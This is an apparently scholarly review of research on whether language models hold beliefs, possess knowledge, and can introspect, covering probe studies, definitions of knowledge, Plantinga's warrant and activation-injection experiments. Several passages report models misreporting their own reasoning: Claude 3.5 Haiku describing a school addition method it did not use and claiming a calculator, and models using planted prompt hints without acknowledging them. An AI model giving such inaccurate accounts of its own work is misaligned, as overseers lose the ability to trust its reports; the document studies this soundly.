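If a model has a degree of belief in its answer, different ways of measuring that belief should roughly agree. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, 200 trivia questions and then sent a follow-up message. The model first got 119 right and 81 wrong. When asked to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, it corrected none of the 81. When told that it was wrong and given the correct answer, it corrected 65.

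Tran measured four signals before and after each message: the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its answer, its judgment of whether that answer was true, and the output of a probe trained to tell right first answers from wrong ones. Tran did not retrain the probe afterwards. All four signals run from 0 to 1, and the table gives their average changes.

| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Probability of the words | Judgement that the answer is true | Probe |
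|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's output rose by 0.38 on average, and by 0.32 on questions that Tran had kept out of its training. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true. The probe could still measure belief, because people can also become surer of a mistake by repeating it. But the model's stated confidence fell while the probe's output rose, and the model's judgement of its own answer hardly moved, so the four signals cannot all measure one degree of belief.

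These signals might each measure something real. A person's willingness to repeat a claim, to bet on it and to call it certain can also differ. But a philosopher who wants to identify belief with an internal signal has to say which one, and why. Tran's evidence is correlational, and the link between the probe and persistence held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and, with some support, Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. The signals disagreed in those four models too.

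### One degree of belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, approach belief through behaviour alone. They reason that if a model acts as though it has a belief, an observer should be able to infer a single degree of belief from some of its answers and use it to predict the others.

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For every case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked for a probability in different ways, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts included a rule, given as a probability threshold, the costs of the two possible errors, or a bet.

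A bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if pr > 1 − p, where p is the probability of the event. This means that

p > 1/(r + 1)

so a bet that wins 2 points is worth taking above a probability of one third. Smolin and Wilder matched the thresholds and error costs to the bets, so that a consistent agent would make the same decision under all three descriptions.

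A single number could encode any behaviour at all if there were no limit on how answers depend on it. Smolin and Wilder therefore required each decision to follow

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z)

where z is the inferred degree of belief, logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The numbers α and β are specific to each prompt and set the threshold and the sharpness of the decision. With a threshold of one third and z = 0.6, a model with β = 1 says "yes" 75 per cent of the time, while one with β = 5 does so 99.6 per cent of the time.

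For the most capable models, the inferred belief correctly ordered new answers in about 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons and explained 60 to 90 per cent of their variation. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Predictions for these models also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on two of the domains and two of the three descriptions and tested them on the rest. Weaker models were much less predictable. They often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet, an effect that nearly disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

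These results partly answer the objection from radical interpretation. In the kidney example, an interpreter could not distinguish a low credence combined with a strong fear of missing cases from a high credence without that fear. Smolin and Wilder gave the models different descriptions of how bad each mistake was, and the strongest model's thresholds stayed close to the instructed ones. An interpreter could still insist that the model has odd beliefs and odd desires that always cancel out, but would have to explain why they cancel out under every description.

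These results don't necessarily conflict with Tran's, because the two studies measured different things. Tran followed changes within a conversation, including signals from inside the model, while Smolin and Wilder compared separate answers across many cases. The models' capability may also matter. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In Tran's small model, stated confidence at the first answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

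For an interpretationist, this kind of success is close to what belief is. Smolin and Wilder do not go that far, and they leave open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state. A representationalist would want to find the state that corresponds to z, change it, and see whether all 16 answers change together. The study covers only yes-or-no questions about uncertain cases, so it does not test whether a model believes the settled facts people usually look up, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas.

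Smolin and Wilder also examined whether beliefs belong to the model as a whole or to a single conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped predict decisions made after another, though less well than they predicted decisions made after the same one. This gives some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation has its own beliefs, but those beliefs also depend substantially on the weights that all the conversations share.

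## Whether a model can know what it outputs

Even if a language model has beliefs, or states close enough to beliefs, one of its true beliefs could still fall short of knowledge, as William's guess about the coin did. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a model can meet or fail, and tried some of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In their example, Llama correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, but whether it knew this depends on the definition.

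### One answer and five definitions

Let p be the claim that platypuses are mammals, and let Bp mean that the model believes p. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. The verdicts in the table are based on the assumption that Llama believes p.

| What knowledge is | In symbols | Does Llama know p? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits the model's other beliefs | p ∧ B⁺p | No |
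| Justified true belief | p ∧ Bp ∧ Jp | Yes |
| Whatever is in the model's store of knowledge, S | p ∈ S | Yes, if S is everything it outputs |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue | p ∧ Bp ∧ Vp | Not tested |
| True belief that leads to other correct beliefs | p ∧ Bp ∧ P(Bq given p → q) > 0.95 | Yes, on little evidence |

Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is merely true belief. He excludes lucky guesses by requiring a belief to belong to a system of beliefs. B⁺p therefore means that the model believes p and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies p is false. Llama correctly answered that platypuses have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

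This test seems too strict. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a rough generalisation, like "birds fly", and then it doesn't contradict Llama's answers about platypuses. If it is a strict claim, the test implies that Llama knows nothing. Fierro and colleagues combine Llama's separate answers into a single belief, and adding its answer that platypuses are mammals makes that belief contradictory. A contradiction implies every claim, including that Paris is not in France. By the same test, most people would know nothing either, since few people's beliefs are entirely consistent.

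Justified true belief requires only that someone can give a rationale for the answer, for example by tracing it to training text that states p or by finding sound reasoning that leads to it. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama for a step-by-step explanation and accepted its reply as a justification. Llama listed fur, milk and warm blood, and added that platypuses are monotremes, which are mammals that lay eggs. But a model can give a good explanation that played no part in producing its original answer. To show that Llama had this justification when it answered "yes", a researcher would have to show that facts like these helped produce that answer.

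The store of knowledge is meant to capture Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is basic and cannot be analysed into belief plus something else. If the store is everything a model outputs, the model would count as knowing its mistakes too. Williamson would reject this, since he holds that people can know only truths. The definition would be more useful if a network kept what it knows in a separate component, but Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had found one.

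Linda Zagzebski's definition of knowledge requires a belief to come from intellectual virtue, which Fierro and colleagues interpret as a cause "motivated only by truthfulness". They suggest testing whether a model can tell reliable training text from unreliable, or whether it recalled its answer or guessed. One check is to delete the word "platypuses" from the question, because if Llama still answered "yes", it would have been guessing.

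The last definition comes from J. L. Austin, who held that knowing something means being able to make correct and relevant assertions about it. Here q stands for any relevant claim that follows from p, and Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold of 95 per cent correct. They conclude that Llama passes, because its belief that mammals do not lay eggs is right about nearly all mammals. But a handful of questions can't establish a rate of 95 per cent. A model that was right exactly 95 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of answering 59 random questions in a row correctly, so a researcher would want roughly that many correct answers in a row.

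### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom called themselves philosophers and 36 per cent computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition on a five-point scale. In the table, the top two points count as agreement and the bottom two as disagreement.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
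| Knowledge is justified true belief | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge is whatever is in the store | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Knowledge comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed |
| Language models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Language models could know things in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

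The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts. Only about 38 respondents were computer scientists, so the difference between 34 and 31 per cent is one person. "Now" meant 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since. The wording may also have affected the answers. The survey did not mention that Sartwell's definition requires believing everything that follows from a claim. It also used the word "useful" for Austin's definition, which may have suggested that all knowledge must serve some practical goal.

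Fierro and colleagues found that the definition philosophers accepted most often was the hardest to test. Most research on what models know uses a definition close to true belief alone, which only 52 per cent of the computer scientists and a smaller share of the philosophers accepted. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists ruled out knowledge in all non-humans, although the question also covered animals.

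### Plantinga's account of proper function

It is hard to say what a network's motives would be. Alvin Plantinga's theory of warrant avoids this difficulty, because it relies on what a faculty is for, and a heart is for pumping blood although it has no motives. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* sets it out, a belief has warrant if it meets roughly four conditions:

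1. Properly functioning cognitive faculties produced it.
2. Those faculties aim at producing true beliefs.
3. Their design plan is a good one, meaning that beliefs they produce in this way, in the environment they were designed for, are very likely to be true.
4. The believer was in that kind of environment.

Plantinga required proper functioning because he thought reliability was not enough for knowledge. He imagines Sam, whose brain lesion gives him mostly false beliefs but also makes him believe he has a brain lesion. That process always produces a true belief, yet Sam doesn't know he has a lesion. Similarly, a hardware fault might corrupt some of a model's weights and make it output a lot of nonsense, along with the statement that its weights are corrupt.

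In the chapter reproduced in Gifford Archives' *Warrant*, Plantinga describes a design plan as a set of triples, each with a circumstance, a response and a purpose. When waste builds up in the blood, the kidneys respond by filtering it, and the purpose is to remove it. The heart also makes a thumping sound, and a refrigerator might squawk when a screwdriver touches one of its wires, but these effects have no purpose and aren't part of the design plan. A true belief that is only a by-product like these has no warrant. Plantinga says that machines, like organisms, have design plans, so his theory doesn't exclude a network just because people built it.

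But nobody planned how Gemma should find a state capital, because training produced the mechanism. Gemma's engineers may have wanted true answers, but Plantinga distinguishes what a thing is for from how it works. In one of his examples, an aeroplane de-icer works just as its inept inventor designed it to, yet never removes ice and sometimes adds some. Looking at what training rewards helps to show what the mechanisms in a network are for.

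### What training aims at

The first stage of training rewards predicting text. Suppose that four out of five writers finish a certain sentence with a popular mistake, and the fifth gives the right answer. If a model gives the mistake a probability of m, its average loss (the number that training reduces) is

−0.8 ln m − 0.2 ln(1 − m)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when m is 0.8. A model that gave the right answer 95 per cent probability would have an average loss of 2.41, nearly five times as much. By this standard, a model that repeats the mistake as often as people do is working properly, so any truth in its answers looks like a by-product.

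This case is simplified, because a model also sees the context. Encyclopaedia writers make fewer mistakes than the average writer, so a model that predicts them well needs to distinguish what careful writers would say from what most people say. Making that distinction brings the model closer to representing what is true, but it is still trained to match the writer.

Developers then train the model to give answers that people approve of. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that this training can give internal states the function of representing the world, because the people who rate the answers care about accuracy. But raters can reward accuracy only as far as they can recognise it. Suppose they notice 30 per cent of false answers and approve of the other 70 per cent, but approve of "I don't know" only half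 the time. Training then favours bluffing over admitting ignorance.

A defender of networks can reply that evolution doesn't select for truth directly either, since it favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce. Plantinga's distinction between proximate and ultimate functions supports this reply. The ultimate function of the kidneys is to keep the animal alive, but their proximate function is to clean the blood, and he puts the proximate function in the design plan. Eyesight could likewise have the function of producing true beliefs because true beliefs help animals survive. A representation of Texas in Gemma could have the function of carrying the fact that Dallas is in Texas because this helped the model predict text.

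The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because evolution also produces beliefs that don't aim at truth. Plantinga gives the example of a patient whose unfounded optimism helps her survive a dangerous illness. Even if her belief that she will recover is true, it has no warrant. So we have to examine the particular mechanism behind an answer. If the same mechanism in a network produces both facts and popular mistakes, its function seems to be reproducing what people write. Anyone who shares Plantinga's wider views also can't rely on evolution here, since he has argued that we would have a reason to distrust our minds if unguided evolution had produced them.

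The source of correction also differs between animals and networks. An animal that misjudges a gap between two rocks falls into it, even if the whole herd misjudged it too. In the first stage of training, a network gets a lower loss for repeating a common mistake. Training against verifiable answers reduces this difference. The model attempts a mathematical problem or writes a program, and software compares the answer with a known solution or runs the program on test cases. A program that crashes fails the test however convincing it looks. If the known solution is correct and the tests are good, the reward depends on whether the answer is right rather than on whether people believe it.

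This is the best case for saying that some of a model's faculties aim at truth, but it covers only questions whose answers can be checked automatically. Checking only final answers also selects for whatever produces correct ones, which could be a sound method or a shortcut that happens to work on the test problems. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or even nonsensical reasoning.

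It's unclear whether any of this carries over to platypuses. All the stages of training adjust the same weights, so the mechanism that recalls facts about animals may serve several purposes. Plantinga allows for this, and also for redesign. Someone who reverses a circuit in a refrigerator to make a food warmer has given it a new design plan, and the old one no longer matters. On this view, a model whose developers retrain it to play Charles Darwin has a new plan too. It may then output the true claim that coral atolls form around sinking islands, but it doesn't know this if a mechanism for portraying Darwin produced the claim.

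Some philosophers would require less than a design plan. *Plantinga-warrant and reliabilist warrant* (2014) argues that it is sometimes enough that someone intended the faculty to produce the reliable results it does. This would make it much easier for a network's outputs to count as knowledge, since developers usually intend correct answers and test for them before releasing a model. A model that is often wrong would still not qualify. Gemma, for example, got so many cities wrong that it is hard to say it knows even the answers it got right.

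### Luck and history

Plantinga later admitted that his four conditions were not sufficient. He imagines parking his Chevrolet van in the football coach's space at Notre Dame, where the coach's staff tow it away and destroy it. Unknown to him, he has just won another Chevrolet van in a contest. If someone asks what he owns, he will answer "a Chevrolet van" and be right only by luck.

A language model can easily end up in the same position. Suppose it learned in training that a certain woman was the mayor of a town. She then lost an election, and won the job back two years later. The model's answer is true again, but it would have given the same answer while she was out of office. Plantinga responded to the van example by requiring favourable immediate circumstances as well as a favourable general environment, though he has had to withdraw several of his definitions of "favourable".

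Other philosophers think Plantinga's conditions demand too much. In a story by Donald Davidson, lightning destroys Davidson and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact duplicate of him. Ernest Sosa argues that this "Swampman" could soon have warranted beliefs, although it has no design plan. Kenneth Boyce and Plantinga answer that Swampman's true beliefs are true only by accident, so they resemble the beliefs in Gettier's cases.

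Neural networks make an accidental duplicate less far-fetched. A random number generator could in principle write a file identical to Gemma's weights. A model with those weights would give the same answers as Gemma, and every probe and intervention would have the same results. If Plantinga is right, the trained model might know things that its duplicate does not, and nobody could tell which was which by inspecting them unless they also knew where the weights came from.

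### Whether the outputs mean anything

All of these definitions assume that there is a claim for the model to know. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's output states one. They argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
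3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means that. They think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. More generally, they argue that any string of sounds or letters could have endlessly many meanings, so a speaker has to attach herself to the conventions of one language. She needn't do so consciously. It is enough that she has a concept corresponding to the word and that a thought containing this concept explains why she said it.

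Some philosophers reject this premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a student who has read only one false statement about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. They think a language model could inherit meanings in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that the student must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to her pet aardvark, she would not be referring to the emperor. Millière and Buckner describe several answers, including Steffen Koch's suggestion that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build it to continue the patterns in human text.

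The premise that models lack the right intentions seems weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but attention then changes it according to the surrounding words, so the two uses can have different activations by the middle layers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models lack these intentions because training teaches them to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy", because how a system learned doesn't fully describe what it learned to do.

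Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard for an unspoken intention is that an internal representation should explain the speaker's words. Editing Gemma's representation of Texas changed its answer, which is evidence of something like this. To defend their premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to show that such a state isn't really about Texas.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models don't respond to meaning. They imagine a community whose language has all the sentences of English but wildly different meanings. If its text had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights. But people mostly write things because they believe them. If "bat" meant "spoon", they would stop writing that bats have wings, and the patterns would change. The text would stay the same only if all the words were reinterpreted together so that every true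 sentence stayed true, and Quine and Davidson showed that human speech can be reinterpreted this way too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that people's experience of bats fixes what they mean by "bat". The real issue would then be contact with the world, and philosophers such as Mandelkern and Linzen think text supplies enough of it.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to what the model knows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from outputs by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot outputs that bats can, she will naturally take "bat" to mean the animal, and may learn something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how she can learn this way if nobody has told her anything.

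### Knower or instrument

Others accept that outputs have meaning but deny that the model is the knower. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, argues that a neural network is best understood as an instrument. Its outputs can carry knowledge if people govern its use properly, but the competence belongs mainly to the practice of training, validating and correcting it. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, deny more directly that language models know, arguing that they lack belief, justification and any ability to evaluate truth.

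Thalmann does think networks have a thin kind of know-how, the ability to perform well in the domain they were trained on. It doesn't require belief in the full human sense, and it is less demanding than the tacit knowledge Davies described. But Thalmann thinks networks lack richer kinds of know-how, because they have no body, don't mean anything by what they do, and learn from records of human life without taking part in it or having to answer to anyone for their mistakes.

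If a model is an instrument, it follows that it knows no facts only if nothing can be both an instrument and a knower, and this seems false. Hospitals train, test and correct radiologists, and a radiologist who has passed every check still knows that there is a tumour on the X-ray. A customs officer uses a sniffer dog as an instrument and relies on it only because someone has validated its performance, but many people would say the dog knows which suitcase contains the drugs. The dog isn't accountable for its mistakes as a colleague would be, but if knowledge required such accountability, animals and small children would have none.

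A thermometer, unlike the dog, has nothing resembling a belief that could combine with others. The instrument view is therefore most convincing for networks that do one narrow job, and less so for a model that uses the same representation of Texas to answer several questions. The instrument view also has a better argument than the one from validation. Thalmann points out that philosophers have traditionally tied belief and justification to a point of view from which the believer can weigh reasons. If knowledge requires such a point of view, a model could be accurate, well trained and full of meaningful representations and still know nothing, unless it has some access to the reasons for its answers.

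## Whether a model has access to the grounds of its outputs

Many internalists hold that a knower must have this kind of access to the grounds of a belief. Laurence BonJour argued for this with the story of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks Norman doesn't know this, because as far as Norman can tell, the belief is no better than a hunch. A model that outputs "Austin" without any access to how it produced that answer would be in much the same position.

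Critics reply that requiring a knower to have access to its grounds is too strict. A dog can know that there is food in its bowl, and a two-year-old can know that her mother is home, though neither can reflect on evidence. Many adults would also fail the requirement, since most people who know that Paris is the capital of France don't remember where they learned it.

Some internalists respond by requiring only that the child be aware of her ground, the sight of her mother, and not that she think of it as evidence. Ernest Sosa instead distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge and requires a perspective on one's own sources only for the second.

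The weaker requirement suits some outputs better than others. If a user pastes in an article and asks about it, the model can quote the sentence that supports its answer. When Gemma answers from memory that Austin is the capital of Texas, it has no such sentence to quote.

### Giving a reason and having it

A model can nearly always give reasons for an output when asked, but those reasons may not be what led to the output. Similarly, a juror might believe a defendant is guilty because she dislikes his face, yet be able to recite good evidence against him. She has good evidence, but her belief isn't based on it, and internalists usually require both for knowledge.

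People are often wrong about the grounds of their own judgments. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites psychological research in which people gave plausible but invented accounts of their own thinking, or failed to notice when an experimenter swapped the option they had chosen for another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar behavior in models. Researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, and the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

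### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95, and their diagram showed two parallel paths to this answer. In the path for approximate size, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5.

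The last digit and a rough estimate are together enough to determine the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the right number is the one closest to it. If the estimate is 92, the answer is 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away.

The team then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach, not the one in the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do them through a separate process; training did not require its explanations to match that process.

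The mismatch barely weakens Haiku's warrant for the sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations, where the model had to predict a number ending in 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9 in one citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. We would expect these results if the model had a general method for adding last digits, and an externalist can count them as some evidence that its answers come from a process that tends to produce true ones.

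Haiku's explanation is a sound argument that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone can check it. But it is also a false report of what happened inside Haiku, so the report can't be knowledge. If Haiku had used the school method, the report would have been true, but Haiku would probably have given the same explanation whatever method it had used, so the report would have been true by luck.

For an internalist, Haiku is like the juror because it has a good reason available that played no part in its original answer. Once the working is in the text, the model can use it, and a second "95" later in the conversation might depend on it.

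A model's written working can also match how it reached its answer. In the same study, the diagram for √0.64 showed Haiku finding the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. For the cosine of 23,423, though, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the diagram suggested that it had guessed.

The question "how did you get that?" arguably invites a textbook method, and a person who adds quickly by habit might give the same reply. If so, a fluent reply is weak evidence about the person's thinking too.

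### What counts as introspection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state to count as introspective:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: it causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this dependence doesn't run through text that the model has already produced.
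4. Metacognitive representation: the model internally represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just put the state into words.

Haiku's account of how it adds fails the first condition, accuracy. A model that describes itself as a transformer because its developers trained it to do so is accurate, but it fails the second condition, that the description depend causally on what it describes. If a model writes about bread for several sentences and then remarks that it seems preoccupied with bread, it may only have read its own output, so it fails the third condition, that the report not rely on that output.

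The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher strengthens the activations for "love" while asking a model what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then continue with "love" only because the stronger activations made that word likely. Lindsey wouldn't count this as meeting the criterion, and grants that the experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet it.

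Philosophers use "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, but others have to go by your face or what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) adapts the idea to language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output text can't.

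They illustrate this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a chatbot picks its next token. One team reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Siyuan Song and colleagues then found that, whatever the setting, the model generally reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked to write a "factual" sentence. Another model judged the temperature just as well from reading the same text.

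Results on self-prediction are mixed as well. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and each did better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that a model is better at predicting models that are more similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey's main experiment planted a concept in a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed. To find a vector for a concept c, Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about c" and subtracted the average for other words. The experiment then added this vector at one layer:

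h ← h + αv_c

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

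The model also reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, which supports internality. To test whether injections simply made "yes" more likely, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on reasons, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's own turn and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that turn, the model more often accepted the word as intended. That answer had some grounding, because it responded to a state that looked like an earlier intention, but the model made up its explanation of why the word had come to mind.

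In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the injection experiment on models whose weights are public. The table gives their results for three versions of Gemma 3 27B: the base model, which has not been trained as an assistant; the assistant; and the assistant with a direction associated with refusing requests removed from its activations. They removed this direction because they suspected that training models to deny having thoughts was hiding the ability to detect injections.

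| Version | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

A "yes" from the base model is no evidence of an injection. A "yes" from the third version is about 9 times as likely with an injection as without one (63.8 against 7.3 per cent). The ordinary assistant gave no false alarms, but it also said "no" in 89.2 per cent of trials with an injection, so its denials are almost no evidence that an injection was absent. Naming an injection was harder than detecting it, and the third version did both in only 24.1 per cent of trials.

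Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same gap in other large open models. The models could detect that something had happened but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This is a serious limit for the access requirement, because someone who senses that something influenced her judgement but can't tell what it was doesn't have access to her grounds.

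### Detecting something unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these results don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require both privileged access and a second-order representation, which is a representation of something about another of the model's representations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would detect many injections without having a second-order representation.

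In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection contained anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could choose only between "injection" and "nothing", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often classified these prompts as injections too. When they could also choose "the prompt", they failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart, with Llama favouring "injection" and Qwen favouring "nothing".

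An obsessive prompt changes a model's activations, so a model that reports an injection may have detected a real change in its state and been wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could fail to detect where its states came from. They conclude that success in Lindsey's task can't show that a model has a monitor, because general sensitivity to oddity would produce the same answers. They couldn't run the test on Claude because outsiders can't edit its activations.

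They also re-examined tasks in which a model has to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. In one, the labels recorded how strongly a model favoured a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a contrary claim in the prompt. A model that could report this would have access to its grounds in the internalist's sense. But a simple classifier given only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better. In the stored-fact task, for example, it was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The models may therefore have based their predictions on the names, perhaps on how common they are.

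In another such task, models seemed able to control their own activations, but a model could succeed by writing a suitable sentence. Aoki and colleagues ran a stricter version in which the model had to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns. They gave it only a score computed from its activations and did not tell it what the score measured. Four models showed no reliable control over their activations.

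In Ferrara's own experiments, eight open models with up to 15 billion weights showed no ability to detect changes to their computation. The models answered questions about whether something had altered it, and Ferrara measured how often a model's detection score was higher for a randomly chosen altered run than for a randomly chosen unaltered one. The result was 50.07 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Yet in the two models where Ferrara tested it, a probe could detect the changes from the activations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' answers didn't.

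### The mechanism behind the reports

If a model's report of an internal change is more than a bias towards "yes", researchers should be able to find the parts of the network that produce it. Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injected changes to two groups of features. The first group, in the layers soon after the injection, responds to unusual activity in many different directions and suppresses the second, which otherwise promotes the answer "no".

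In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a harder question. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". The text was the same either way, and they scored only the first token of the answer. A random guess at the position would be right 10 per cent of the time.

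| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These models are no larger than Ferrara's, but Zou and colleagues chose the injection layer, the injection strength and the 300 concepts that gave the most accurate reports. Their figures therefore show what the models can do under favourable conditions, and even then Llama often reported an injection that hadn't happened.

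The researchers found two sets of attention heads, the units in a layer's attention step. "Gate" heads affect whether the model reports a position, and "router" heads affect which position it reports. When the researchers supplied gate outputs from an injection at one position and router outputs from an injection at another, the models reported the router's position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5 per cent. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed the reports even when the router heads still carried information about the position.

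Zou and colleagues answer Singh's criticism in two ways. First, neither random vectors of the same size nor putting the concept words into the text produced correct reports, so the models weren't responding merely to the size of a disturbance or to odd words. Second, they deny that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. They count a report as introspective access if it is grounded and internal, and isn't just the change put into words.

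This dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues think it requires a representation of a representation, and a circuit that opens a gate when something is unusual may or may not contain one. The access requirement raises a different difficulty, because a model that can locate a disturbance may have no access to why it answered "Austin", just as a driver who hears that the engine sounds wrong may have no idea how it works.

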